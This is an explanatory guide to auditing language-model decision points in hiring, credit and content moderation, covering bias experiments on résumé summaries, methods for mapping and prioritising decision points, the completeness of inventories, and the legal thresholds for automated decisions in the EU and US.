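# Auditing where language-model outputs affect job applicants, borrowers and moderated users

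## Who is affected, and what an audit of automated decisions is

An audit of automated decisions checks how a computer system's output changes what happens to people, and whether those changes are accurate, fair and lawful. Employers use such systems to sort job applications, lenders to judge who will repay a loan, and online platforms to decide which posts stay up. Some of these systems now contain a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text and answers in ordinary sentences. The job applicants, borrowers and platform users affected did not choose to have a language model involved in these decisions.

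An employer hiring a chief executive might receive several hundred résumés and have a language model condense each into four sentences, three on the applicant's work history and one on how well that history fits the job. The recruiter then decides whom to call from these summaries. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) tested a nearly identical arrangement with synthetic résumés and real job postings. For one résumé, the researchers changed only the name. Under an Asian woman's name, the model described what the applicant could do, citing "the ability to direct staff, collaborate with the board". Under a Black man's name, it described what the applicant had already done, listing "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability".

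Neither the applicant nor the recruiter can notice a problem with the summary, because the applicant never sees it and the recruiter sees only one version, with the facts in order and nothing to compare it with. In the experiment, 99.6% of the summaries also left out the applicant's first name, and none used "he" or "she".

That pair is an extreme case. Across nearly a million summaries by four models, the factual sentences barely changed when the name did, and the average tone did not change. The differences appeared in a minority of cases. To see whether they mattered, the researchers had two models judge applicants as a recruiter would, scoring each one's fit from 1 to 10, and counted how often two versions of the same applicant fell on opposite sides of a pass mark of 6. When the judges saw only the evaluative sentence, one split 8.8% of pairs and the other 10.2%. When they read the résumé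 itself, the figures were 5.6% and 2.9%. When they saw all four sentences, both split 4.4% of pairs, which is about as consistent as when they read the résumé. No human recruiter took part, and all four summarising models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so the size of the effect in a real office is unknown, but neither the applicant nor the recruiter can see it, whatever its size.

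### Why the harm stays out of sight

A rejected applicant knows only their own outcome, but detecting discrimination requires comparing outcomes across applicants. This was true long before language models. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) cites a classic field experiment in which identical résumés drew 50% more callbacks under White-sounding names than under African American ones, a difference no single applicant could have found.

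Job applicants may know that a machine took part in assessing them if they used the tool themselves. For *Recruitment rewired*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to its *Key findings*, candidates would have known that automated tools were in use because the tools were an obvious part of the process. These included games that assess behaviour, psychometric tests and video interviews. Candidates can't see a summary that appears only on the recruiter's screen. Even with the visible tools, most of the privacy notices the ICO reviewed were too general to tell candidates how the employer was processing their information.

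Many employers believed that their tools only supported human decisions, but the regulator thought that some of those tools might be making the decisions. Only a few employers regularly reviewed outcomes for bias. The employers had volunteered to talk to the regulator, so they were probably more careful than most.

Deployers, the organisations that put a model to use, also get little feedback from the people it rejects. Recruiters complain when the software is slow, and managers complain when a new hire cannot do the job, but a good applicant whom the software screened out goes elsewhere without complaining. In the *2026 Talent Trends* survey by SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, 36% of respondents did not track candidates' experience. Among the rest, the most common measure was the share of job offers that candidates accept, which leaves out everyone who never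 got an offer. Similarly, a bank learns when a borrower defaults but never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid.

Courts do little to fill the gap. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* points out that a plaintiff would often need hiring data on many other candidates to prove the case, and the employer holds that data. When Amazon discovered that its résumé tool was biased against women, it shut the tool down without telling the public, which learned about it a few years later from a Reuters reporter.

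### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Someone whose treatment depends on a model's output and who did not choose the system | A borrower whose loan application a model ranks |
| Deployer | The organisation that uses the model in its own work | The bank that makes the loan |
| Vendor | The company that supplies the model or the product built on it | The software firm that sells the bank its ranking tool |
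| Decision point | A step in a workflow at which a model's output can change what happens to an affected person | A model summarises a résumé before a recruiter picks whom to call |
| Adverse outcome | A result that leaves the person worse off | A higher interest rate |
| Protected characteristic | A trait on which the law forbids discrimination | Age, or disability |
| Proxy | A neutral-looking input that carries information about a protected characteristic | A postcode, in a city whose neighbourhoods divide by race |
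| Disparate treatment | Treating people differently because of a protected characteristic | A recruiter instructs the model to prefer applicants under 40 |
| Disparate impact | A neutral rule that harms one protected group more than another without sufficient justification | An employer rejects anyone with a career gap, which removes more women than men, though the job does not need unbroken service |
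| False positive | A harmless case that the system wrongly flags | A filter removes a nurse's post on breast cancer as nudity |
| False negative | A case that the system should flag and does not | The same filter leaves up a fraudulent investment advert |

A proxy can be something nobody would think to list as an input, such as a single word in a résumé. According to Anzenberg and colleagues, Amazon's tool learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Removing the field for sex from the application form would not have prevented this.

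The meaning of "positive" varies between systems. In content moderation, a positive is a flagged post, so false positives hurt the person who wrote it. Some hiring vendors call a *suitable* candidate a positive, so false negatives are the errors that hurt applicants. An auditor should check what a vendor counts as a positive before interpreting its error rates.

"Vendor" can also cover more than one company. In *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies*, Gray and Rice (2026) distinguish the provider of the general-purpose model, the developer who builds a hiring product on it, and the employer. The employer may have a contract only with the developer and no direct relationship with the company that trained the model.

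What counts as a decision point is debatable. Gray and Rice, whose guide drew on experts from LinkedIn, Workday and other sellers of HR software, give summarisation as an example of a relatively lower-risk use. The experiment with the chief executive's résumé suggests otherwise, at least for summaries that include a judgement. Gray and Rice acknowledge that a low-risk use can influence a significant decision later on, and they include closeness to the final decision among their four risk factors. A broad definition is safer for an audit, because a harmful step that nobody lists will not get tested, and listing a harmless one takes only an hour or so.

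### How widely employers, lenders and platforms use AI

The soundest recent figure for AI use in hiring comes from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, SHRM's survey of 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025. It found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting and 39% used it somewhere in HR. Among the largest organisations, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of small ones. Since large employers also receive the most applications, the share of applicants who encounter an AI system is probably well above 27%. SHRM reports that screening and matching résumés is among the most common recruiting uses.

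Some published estimates are much higher. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions, based on an online poll of 1,000 US human-resources employees in March 2026. The poll is a poor basis for estimating how many organisations use AI, because the company sells help with résumés and a poll of individual employees counts a big employer many times.

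The longest series of surveys on AI use in finance comes from the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024) found that 75% of firms were using AI, up from 58% in 2022. The 2026 survey put the figure at 86%, according to *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026). Participation was voluntary (Whittaker, 2026), and the survey covers the whole financial sector, so 86% is not the share of lenders that let a model judge borrowers. Lenders do use AI this way, however. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) lists creditworthiness assessment and credit scoring among the uses of AI in EU banking.

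Public data on content moderation count decisions instead of firms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to file a statement of reasons in a public database when they restrict a user's content. Platforms must also disclose there whether they used automated means. The entries do not distinguish language models from keyword filters or image matchers, so nobody can use them to count how many removals began with a language model.

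Most of the surveys also count language models together with other kinds of "AI", including the kind of statistical scoring that lenders have used for decades. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, foundation models, the class that includes large language models, made up 17% of all AI uses.

### What changes when a language model replaces a score

An older scoring model takes a fixed list of inputs, such as income, debts and years at the same address, and returns a number. The same inputs give the same number. An auditor can compare the numbers for two groups.

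A language model often returns prose, so an auditor must first decide what to measure in it. Nghiem and colleagues had to score every evaluative sentence for "agency", meaning how far it presents the applicant as someone who takes initiative. Counts of positive and negative words did not change, so they would have missed the effect entirely.

Identical inputs can also produce different outputs. Nghiem and colleagues ran every case twice, changing only the random seed. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name sharply changed the wording of the output, rerunning the original name did too. Much of the apparent sensitivity to names was therefore general instability. Because outputs are this unstable, the instructions staff type and the phrases applicants choose are part of the system under audit. For example, a recruiter can change the screening criteria, without telling anyone, by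 adding "we want someone energetic" to the prompt.

The model itself can also change while the product keeps its name. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from four UK regulators, warned that earlier performance figures may not hold after retraining. When a deployer rents a model over the internet, the vendor decides when to retrain it and may not announce the change. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that more than half of the systems that matter most at these firms use AI from outside suppliers. An audit result for a rented model should include the exact model version and the date, so that people can later tell what was audited.

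Organisations usually buy scoring models through procurement, which leaves a record, but anyone with a browser can use a chatbot without that process. SHRM found that 23% of organisations used AI elsewhere in the business but not in HR. A recruiter at one of these organisations can paste forty résumés into the company assistant and ask for the best five, and an inventory of HR software will not include that decision point.

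### Four kinds of audit

Audits vary greatly in depth. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum sorts them into governance audits, which examine policies and paperwork; empirical audits, which examine inputs and outputs; and technical audits, which examine the data and source code. A deployer who rents a language model can do little technical auditing, since the vendor or the vendor's own supplier holds the model. It is more useful here to divide audits by what the auditor examines, which splits empirical audits into two kinds used to answer different questions and adds a kind that the regulators' scheme does not treat separately.

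In an audit of documents and controls, the auditor reads policies, contracts, risk assessments and vendor reports, and interviews the people responsible. This can reveal that nobody is accountable for a decision, or that no time is set aside for the promised human review, but not what happened to anyone. The ICO acknowledges this limit in its inquiry into recruitment, which examined organisational processes and so describes only potential harms. Brookings gives a worse example. The hiring vendor HireVue hired an auditing firm, ORCAA, which examined only the documentation of one assessment and analysed neither data nor models. HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release.

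**An audit of real decisions** uses a log of past cases to compare results between groups, usually through the impact ratio, which is one group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. Of the four kinds of audit, this comes closest to measuring harm that has occurred, and it captures the effect of the recruiter or loan officer as well as the model's. However, it reveals little about causes, and the auditor needs access to the log and some way of knowing each person's group. It can also find no disparity between groups when individuals are being treated arbitrarily. In the résumé experiment, the judges who saw only the evaluative sentence did not meaningfully favour any group, yet their scores for the same applicant varied more with the name than when they read the résumé.

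In one kind of audit, the auditor writes test cases, feeds them to the model and compares the answers, most often in matched pairs that differ in one cue. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), one version of a sales assistant's résumé opens with "Mr. Daniel Hill (he/him)", and the female version lists the same job history. Average length differs by at most 1.3 words between versions, so length cannot explain a gap in the results. Because the auditor controls what changes, this kind of audit can show whether the cue caused a difference in the answers, and it can be run before the system is used on real applicants. It cannot show how often such cases arise or what a recruiter does with the output. The UK regulators add that a test rarely reproduces the conditions of live use and can never cover every input.

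An audit can combine documents, data and test cases. Researchers at Northeastern University examined seven models from the hiring vendor Pymetrics, along with its documentation, data and source code, and generated artificial data to stress-test the modelling code. They did not tell the company in advance what they would look at. But Brookings notes that the published results left out the bias statistics for the finished models.

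An audit of treatment after the decision checks whether people received a notice, whether it gave the real reason, whether they could reach a human with the power to reverse the result, and whether any correction lasted. The ICO found that many employers already had ordinary procedures for contesting hiring decisions that they could build on, even where they had not recognised the decisions as automated. This kind of audit finds appeal processes that don't work and errors that the deployer confirmed but never repaired. It cannot produce an error rate, because people appeal only when they know that something happened and think an appeal is worth the trouble.

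## Mapping the points where a model's output reaches a person

An audit needs a list of decision points, and asking each department which AI it uses is a poor way to get one. Under a 2023 law, California state agencies must report every automated system that makes or assists decisions with serious effects on people, for example in employment, credit or health care. In the first year they reported none, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). A year later the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) listed six in use, including one the prison service had run for at least a decade. The department attributed the increase to better questioning, such as meetings with agencies about what their systems did.

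A more reliable method is to search once starting from the harm and once from the software, then trace some finished cases to find what both searches missed.

### Working backwards from the outcome

The auditor first lists every adverse outcome the organisation can produce. An employer can leave an application unread, refuse an interview or make a lower offer. A lender can refuse a loan, charge more for one, freeze an account or sell a debt to a collector. A platform can remove a post, show it to fewer people, suspend its author or ignore a report from a user who faces harassment.

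The status codes in the case-management software are a better source for this list than letter templates or staff's memory, because every case has to end in one of them. Codes such as "incomplete", "withdrawn" and "expired" are worth checking closely, because they can include applicants who lost the job without anyone rejecting them. This happens, for example, when the software cannot read an applicant's scanned certificate and marks the file incomplete.

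For each outcome, the auditor asks who or what triggered it, what information they had, and where that information came from. The auditor repeats these questions for each source until they reach an outside record or something the affected person supplied. Suppose a recruiter did not call an applicant. The recruiter was working from a shortlist that a ranking model had produced from a table of skills and dates. Another model had filled in that table from a PDF the applicant submitted. The recruiter probably knows about the ranking but not about the model that read the PDF.

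### Working forwards from the software

The forward search starts from every model in use and follows its output until it reaches a person or a dead end.

An audit can begin with contracts, but many do not mention AI. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) that officials at the federal tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), did not know that ID.me, the contractor that verifies taxpayers' identities, was using AI. As of May 2025, the agency still had thousands of contracting documents to examine. Its procurement staff warned that keyword searches have limits because a contract specifies the result the agency wants and may not name the technology.

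An auditor should therefore search for functions as well, such as "screening", "matching", "verification" and "prioritisation", and ask each vendor in writing which features rely on a model and whose model it is. A refusal is useful information, and NIST, the US standards agency, advises organisations to treat a supplier's obstruction of this kind of mapping as a sign of increased risk.

Invoices reveal some model use that contracts miss, because a provider that charges by usage appears in the accounts even when a team signed up with a company credit card. Lists of software accounts show who has a chatbot licence. The auditor should also list custom assistants, which many chatbots let staff save for colleagues to reuse. The California Department of Technology reports that in spring 2025 one campus of the California State University was developing a customised GPT to pick out job applicants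 who met the minimum qualifications. The only safeguard in the project's inventory entry is "human review". The university dropped the project that October.

Vendors also add AI features to products that the organisation bought years ago, sometimes switched on by default and without a new contract or invoice. To find these features, someone has to check the administrator settings of every product that handles applicants, borrowers or users, and read the release notes published since the last map. California's reviewers asked agencies whether a system's automated features were on, and the California Science Center withdrew one entry partly because its features were off. An audit should still list such features, because an administrator can turn them on in seconds.

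Unapproved use by staff is the hardest to find. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, says a third of organisations do not require employees to disclose when they have used AI in their work. The Daily Star's *Most companies can't control their own AI, survey finds* reports on a vendor-sponsored survey of 235 technology and security leaders in the US and UK, in which 75% of organisations had discovered unapproved AI tools. Neither figure measures how many unapproved tools were used in decisions about people.

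Network logs can show that someone opened a chatbot, but usually not what they pasted into it, and they show nothing from a personal phone. Interviews work better if management first promises in writing not to punish honest answers. Asking a recruiter to demonstrate how they handled yesterday's applications will reveal more than asking "Do you use AI?", partly because people disagree about what counts as using AI.

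### Replaying finished cases

Both searches depend on what people remember and what documents record. To check them, the auditor draws a random sample of finished cases and goes through each one with the staff who handled it, screen by screen, from submission to outcome. A status that changed when no staff were working, or a paragraph that nobody remembers writing, points to a step missing from the map.

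The sample size depends on how rare a step the auditor wants to catch. If a hidden step occurs in a share *p* of cases, a random sample of *n* cases will include at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A sample of 60 cases has a 95% chance of including a step that occurs in one case in twenty, but only a 45% chance of including one that occurs in one in a hundred. Reaching 95% for the rarer step takes about 300 cases. Drawing separate samples from each office, application channel and status code helps, because unusual steps cluster in unusual cases.

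Comparing the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many decision points both searches missed. Suppose the backward search found 20 points and the forward search found 15, with 12 on both lists, for a total of 23. The forward search found 12 of the backward search's 20, or 60%. If it found 60% of all decision points, its 15 imply a total of 25, so two are still missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The calculation assumes that a point missed by one search is no harder to find with the other. That is rarely true, since both searches would miss a chatbot used on a personal phone, for example, so the real number missing is probably higher.

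### The record for each decision point

Each decision point gets one record. The example below describes a résumé summariser like the one in the chief-executive experiment.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Input | The résumé, the job description and the recruiter's typed instructions |
| Output | Four sentences |
| Who or what reads it next | A recruiter, who opens the résumé itself in about one case in ten |
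| What it does: decides, ranks, summarises or only drafts | Summarises |
| People affected per month | 10,000 |
| Possible adverse outcome | No interview |
| Can anyone notice an error? | Hardly: the applicant never sees the summary and the recruiter sees one version |
| Can anyone reverse it? | The recruiter can, until someone else gets the job |

The entry for what the output does should describe how staff use it in practice. A draft that they send unchanged functions as a decision. One of California's follow-up questions was whether a system gave a simple output for immediate use or a more complex one that fed a wider review. A recruiter who never opens the résumé relies on the model's summary alone, even though a summary looks like the second, milder kind of output. The example therefore records how often the next reader goes back to the source.

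A model with several uses needs a separate record for each one. The IRS built a model to select tax returns for research audits, and two other business units later used it to pick taxpayers for audit by risk, but the agency kept only one entry for it. GAO wanted separate entries because each use affects different taxpayers and carries its own risks. The IRS disagreed, arguing that all the uses had a similar goal. GAO's approach is better for finding harm, because a model can work well on the returns it was built for and badly on others.

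The last field should name who can reverse the result. California's prison department uses an automated score of a prisoner's risk of reoffending, and the top score bars the prisoner from certain community re-entry programmes. The department cannot change the score, so a prisoner who thinks it is wrong has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal record behind it. If the field contained only "appeal available", a reader would not know that the appeal goes to the county.

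It also helps to record whether the auditor observed each step or only heard about it. If the map turns out to be wrong, the steps the auditor only heard about are the first to check.

### Three short maps

The maps below show typical workflows. Real ones differ, and few organisations will use a model at every step. A step marked "indirect" affects people through a later step, or through a delay or a loss of reach that nobody logs as a decision. Inventories tend to miss indirect steps.

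**Hiring**

| Step | What the model produces | Who or what uses it next | Possible adverse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advert targeting (indirect) | A choice of who sees the advert | The advertising platform | A suitable person never hears of the job |
| Résumé parsing (indirect) | A table of jobs, dates and skills | The ranking model, or a filter | A misread date becomes a career gap |
| Summary | A few sentences on each applicant | The recruiter | No call |
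| Ranking | An ordered list | The recruiter, who stops reading partway down | Nobody reads the application |
| Rejection message | A drafted email | The applicant | A wrong reason, or no mention of how to ask for a review |

Advert targeting often happens in another company's software and is paid for from the marketing budget, so a search of HR systems will not find it. The people it excludes never apply, so the employer has no record of them. A parser belongs on the list even if it seems minor. If it drops a nursing licence because the applicant put it in a page header, every later step will treat that nurse as unlicensed.

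**Credit**

| Step | What the model produces | Who or what uses it next | Possible adverse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document extraction (indirect) | Income and spending figures from payslips and bank statements | The scoring model | Understated income, so a refusal or a smaller loan |
| Case summary | A short account of the application | The loan officer | The officer overlooks a good explanation for a missed payment |
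| Score or recommendation | A number, or "refuse" | The loan officer, or an automatic cut-off | Refusal or a higher rate |
| Stated reasons | Text for the refusal letter | The applicant | The applicant fixes the wrong problem |
| Collections (indirect) | An order of calls, or a drafted message | The collections team | A borrower in hardship gets pressure when a payment plan was available |

In the US, a lender that refuses an applicant must send an adverse action notice stating its reasons. If a separate score decides the application and a language model then drafts the reasons, the model can write something plausible but false. An applicant might then spend a year paying off a card that had nothing to do with the refusal. A project that maps "lending decisions" may also leave out collections, where the borrower already owes the money and cannot go to a competitor.

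**Content moderation**

| Step | What the model produces | Who or what uses it next | Possible adverse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling examples (indirect) | Labels that train the detection model | The detection model | The detector repeats the labelling model's mistakes on live posts |
| Detection | A flag | The review queue, or automatic removal | A harmless post goes into review or disappears |
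| Queue order (indirect) | A priority for each case | The reviewers | A report of threats waits for days |
| Decision | A ruling, or a summary of the evidence for a reviewer | The platform's enforcement system | A removed post or a suspended account |
| Reduced visibility | A lower rank in other users' feeds | The feed | The post stays up but few people see it |
| Appeal sorting (indirect) | A priority, or a label such as "duplicate" | The appeals team, or nobody | A valid appeal gets no reading |

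Large platforms do not usually run a language model on every post, because that is too slow and expensive. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms tend to reserve language models for grey areas such as sarcasm, which smaller, faster models handle poorly. The survey also describes language models that summarise long comment threads for human reviewers and draft the explanations that users receive. An auditor who asks only about detection would therefore miss some of the places where a language model affects the result.

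The labelling step is the easiest to overlook because the labelling model may never process a live post. Kath and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison in which some models, such as Flan-T5, labelled too few messages as abusive, while GPT-3.5 and other models tuned on human feedback labelled too many. Those models are old, but a labelling model of any age can pass its errors on to a detector. A platform that trains its detector on over-cautious labels will probably flag harmless posts, and an auditor who lists only the models now running will not find the cause.

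### Deciding what to test first

A finished map may have dozens of points, and the number of people affected is easy to get but can be a very poor way to sort them. In an invented example, a bank uses a summariser on 10,000 job applications a month and rejects 90% of the applicants. Its fraud flag freezes 180 customers' accounts a month, with no appeal. Sorting by the number of people affected would put the fraud flag far below the summariser, even though the frozen customers have no way to challenge the decision.

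The important figure is how many people get a worse result because of the model's errors. Comparing 10,000 with 180 makes the summariser look more than fifty times as important, but the 10,000 counts everyone whose résumé goes in, while the 180 counts only people who suffer an adverse outcome. Comparing 9,000 rejections with 180 freezes is fairer but still misleading, because the bank has room for only 1,000 applicants at the next stage and would reject 9,000 whatever software it used.

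Suppose the summaries change the result for 2% of applicants, or 200 people. Since the number of places is fixed, half of them gain a place and the other 100 are wrongly rejected each month, losing a place they would have won on the full résumé. Suppose also that a quarter of the fraud flags are wrong, so that 45 innocent customers are flagged. The ratio of applicants to customers has then fallen from fifty to one to about two to one.

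The order reverses when we account for how long each harm lasts. Someone who misses out on an interview loses one chance at one job and can apply elsewhere the next day, but a customer with a frozen account cannot reach their money, and the freeze does not end without an appeal. After a year, 540 innocent customers are locked out. If each month's freezes happen at the start of the month, these customers have by then gone a combined 3,510 months without their accounts.

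Auditors should check the fraud flag first, which also takes less time to check than the summariser. At fifteen minutes each, one person can review all 180 cases in 45 hours. They should check the summariser soon after, because the 2% figure is a guess. At 10%, the summariser would wrongly reject 500 people a month, and if they came mostly from one protected group, the bank might also be breaking the law.

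The number of people affected each month can also be low and then rise suddenly. KPBS reports that a fraud detection system at California's employment department paused benefits for 600,000 people in the last week of 2020. An auditor should find out who can change a flag's threshold and what limits the number of people the flag can affect at once.

Gray and Rice suggest combining risk factors by adding up weighted scores, letting the worst factor set the level, or escalating whenever any one factor becomes critical. Adding up scores is risky here because a point that affects few people can get a low total even if they have no way to appeal. A safer rule is to audit a point in the first batch, whatever its volume, if an error there can make someone lose their income, home or money and nobody can notice or reverse it. The auditor can then rank the rest by the estimated number of people whose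 result the model makes worse, weighted by how much each person loses.

### What the standards and government tools cover

Three widely used tools cover parts of this work. *AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005, 2025) is an international standard that offers guidance to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It treats people directly affected by a system separately from other interested parties. It also covers unintended uses, system failures and foreseeable misuse, and includes a sample template. Organisations set their own thresholds for sensitive uses. The assessment is organised around one AI system, which suits a vendor better than an applicant whose résumé passes through four systems in a row. An employer could assess all four properly without ever following one person through them.

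The guide to the Map function of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework comes closer to tracing how a system affects a person. It suggests that organisations examine how changes in a system's performance affect later events, such as the number of candidates who get a job interview. It also suggests that they document which populations a system affects, list third-party models and data, review "off-label" uses, and estimate the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. Organisations can choose their own scale, such as red, amber and green, so two employers could follow the advice and still rate the same summariser differently. NIST is now revising the framework and plans to update the guide afterwards.

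The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is mandatory under the federal government's directive on automated decisions. Departments must complete it before a system goes live, as with the fundamental rights impact assessment in the EU's AI Act. They answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards. The total score places the system on one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements. Several questions cover how long a decision lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. An earlier version of the tool's guidance placed brief, reversible decisions at the bottom of the scale and irreversible, perpetual ones at the top.

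Questions about impact carry at most 52 points, the question about decision type carries 8, and questions about data carry 55. A system with the maximum on impact and decision type and zero elsewhere would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, which is only "moderate impact". Real systems pick up points elsewhere, but a harsh decision based on mundane data can still score lower than it should.

A bigger problem for an auditor is that, under the guidance, a department that does not know an answer should choose the option with the lowest score. A system therefore appears safer the less its department knows about it. An audit should instead treat an unknown as the worst plausible answer until someone checks.

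These tools help to describe and weigh a decision point once it has been mapped, but none of them is a method for finding points that nobody has reported.

### How complete real inventories are

Most of the evidence comes from governments, because they have to publish lists of their AI systems and auditors check those lists. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) counted 433 AI systems at 70 government organisations and found only 5% of them in the public algorithm register. Part of that gap may be legitimate, since 167 of the systems were still experimental. The auditors also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. Employers have the same incentive when they decide for themselves whether a law covers their tool. The count of 433 also understates total AI use. It relied on what organisations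 reported about themselves (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2024) and left out ad hoc use of tools such as ChatGPT by staff (NL Times, 2024).

In the US, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in the 2022 AI inventories of 15 of 20 federal agencies. By June 2025 the IRS had listed 126 active uses, but GAO found that 62 entries had at least one quality problem and that tools used to build criminal cases were missing. After heavy staff cuts, the IRS's AI governance team had decided to accept partial entries because it considered a name and a contact better than no entry. That is reasonable for a first pass, as long as someone later fills the gaps.

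The Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024 and released its first in March 2026, according to MeriTalk. For most of that period, its officials believed they had nothing to report. Yet a senator pointed out in a letter, described by ExecutiveGov, that the agency had publicly acknowledged using AI to detect fraud in its loan programmes.

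Even a careful inventory can be designed to cover only some tools. The UK had published 125 records of algorithmic tools when the OECD's AI policy site last described the scheme. The government's target covered every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March 2025, but not the tools of public bodies attached to those departments. California's latest report is much better than its first, but it omits the state university's contract for ChatGPT.

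Evidence about companies is much weaker. Larridin, which sells software for measuring AI use, surveyed more than 350 senior leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees and reports that 38% have a complete inventory of their AI applications. Larridin profits from a low figure, but 38% could also be too high, because leaders who believe their inventory is complete may not know what is missing, as was the case for California's agencies in their first year.

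Inventories also go out of date quickly. Eleven federal agencies reported 571 AI uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). Their reported uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. A 2023 inventory would have lacked at least 539 of the 2024 entries, nearly half. Canada requires departments to update a system's assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. For a rented language model, a new model version or a change to the standing instructions should also trigger an update.

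## Working out which legal duties apply at each point

A finished map shows where a model's output reaches people, but not which legal duties the deployer has to them. To work that out, the auditor adds four facts to each record: where the affected person lives, what the decision is about, how much the output influences it, and when the vendor first put the system on the market. Influence causes most of the difficulty because many laws exclude software that merely helps a human decide, but set different limits on how much it can help.

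### How much influence is enough

Suppose 300 people apply for a job and a language model ranks them. The recruiter reads the top 40 applications, leaving the other 260 unopened, and calls ten people.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It probably covers the decision about the applicant ranked 200th, because no human judged that application. The recruiter read the application ranked 35th, so Article 22 probably does not cover that decision unless the recruiter relied heavily on the ranking.

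California's new privacy rules divide the applicants in much the same way. They apply when software replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they do not apply if a human knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The recruiter may have met these conditions for the 40 applicants but cannot have met them for the 260.

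New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, uses the phrase "substantially assist or replace", which the city's rules define more narrowly than it sounds. The phrase covers only outputs that an employer relies on alone, weights above every other criterion, or uses to overrule a human conclusion.

Colorado's threshold is much lower. Under *Senate Bill 26-189*, an output "materially influences" a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking people. Draft rules published in August 2026 would presume such influence whenever a ranking concerns the applicant, the decision-maker has seen it, and it agrees with the result. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top of it would trigger the presumption.

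The US Chamber of Commerce, the business federation, objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that it also covers a trained reviewer who reaches the model's conclusion independently. That is true, but the October draft lets an employer rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. Without a presumption, employers would judge for themselves how much their tools influence decisions, and the UK regulator's recruitment inquiry suggests that some would underestimate that influence.

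| Law | How much influence brings it in | Ranked 200th, unread | Ranked 35th, read and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision rests solely on automated processing | Probably covered | Only if the recruiter drew strongly on the ranking |
| California privacy rules | The output replaces human judgement | Probably covered | Not if the recruiter's review was genuine |
| New York City Local Law 144 | The output stands alone, outweighs every other criterion or overrules a human | Probably covered | Only if the ranking outweighed everything else |
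| Connecticut SB 5 | The output is a "substantial factor" | Covered | Probably covered |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Covered | Presumed covered under the draft rules |
| EU AI Act | The vendor intended the system for recruitment, with narrow exceptions | Covered | Covered |

One product can therefore create different duties towards two people on the same list. The record for a ranking tool should include how far down the list staff read and how often they depart from the ranking, because those figures help settle most of these tests.

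Summaries are harder to classify. Colorado excludes tools that staff use solely to summarise information for human review, unless the system produces a recommendation, prediction or other inference that materially influences the decision. In the chief-executive summaries, Colorado's law probably doesn't cover the work history but probably does cover the sentence judging the applicant's fit. Deleting that sentence would simplify the employer's legal position and remove the part most sensitive to the applicant's name.

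### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. The uses listed in Annex III include recruitment software that targets job adverts, filters applications or evaluates candidates, and software that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores. The Act's recitals explain that hiring tools can shape someone's career and livelihood and repeat old patterns of discrimination, and that a credit score can determine access to housing, electricity or a phone.

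Content moderation is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, but platforms already have duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the AI Act in July, makes the DSA's risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry" for examining AI built into the largest platforms. Smaller platforms are exempt from those assessments and audits, and the high-risk rules don't apply to them either when they let a language model delete posts.

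The list has exceptions. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems for detecting financial fraud are not high-risk credit systems. Article 6(3) also exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk because it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a human has already finished, checks past human decisions for unusual patterns, or prepares for an assessment. These Article 6(3) exemptions do not apply if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work or their finances. A model that copies dates from a résumé into a table may qualify as performing a narrow procedural task, but one that ranks applicants almost certainly profiles them.

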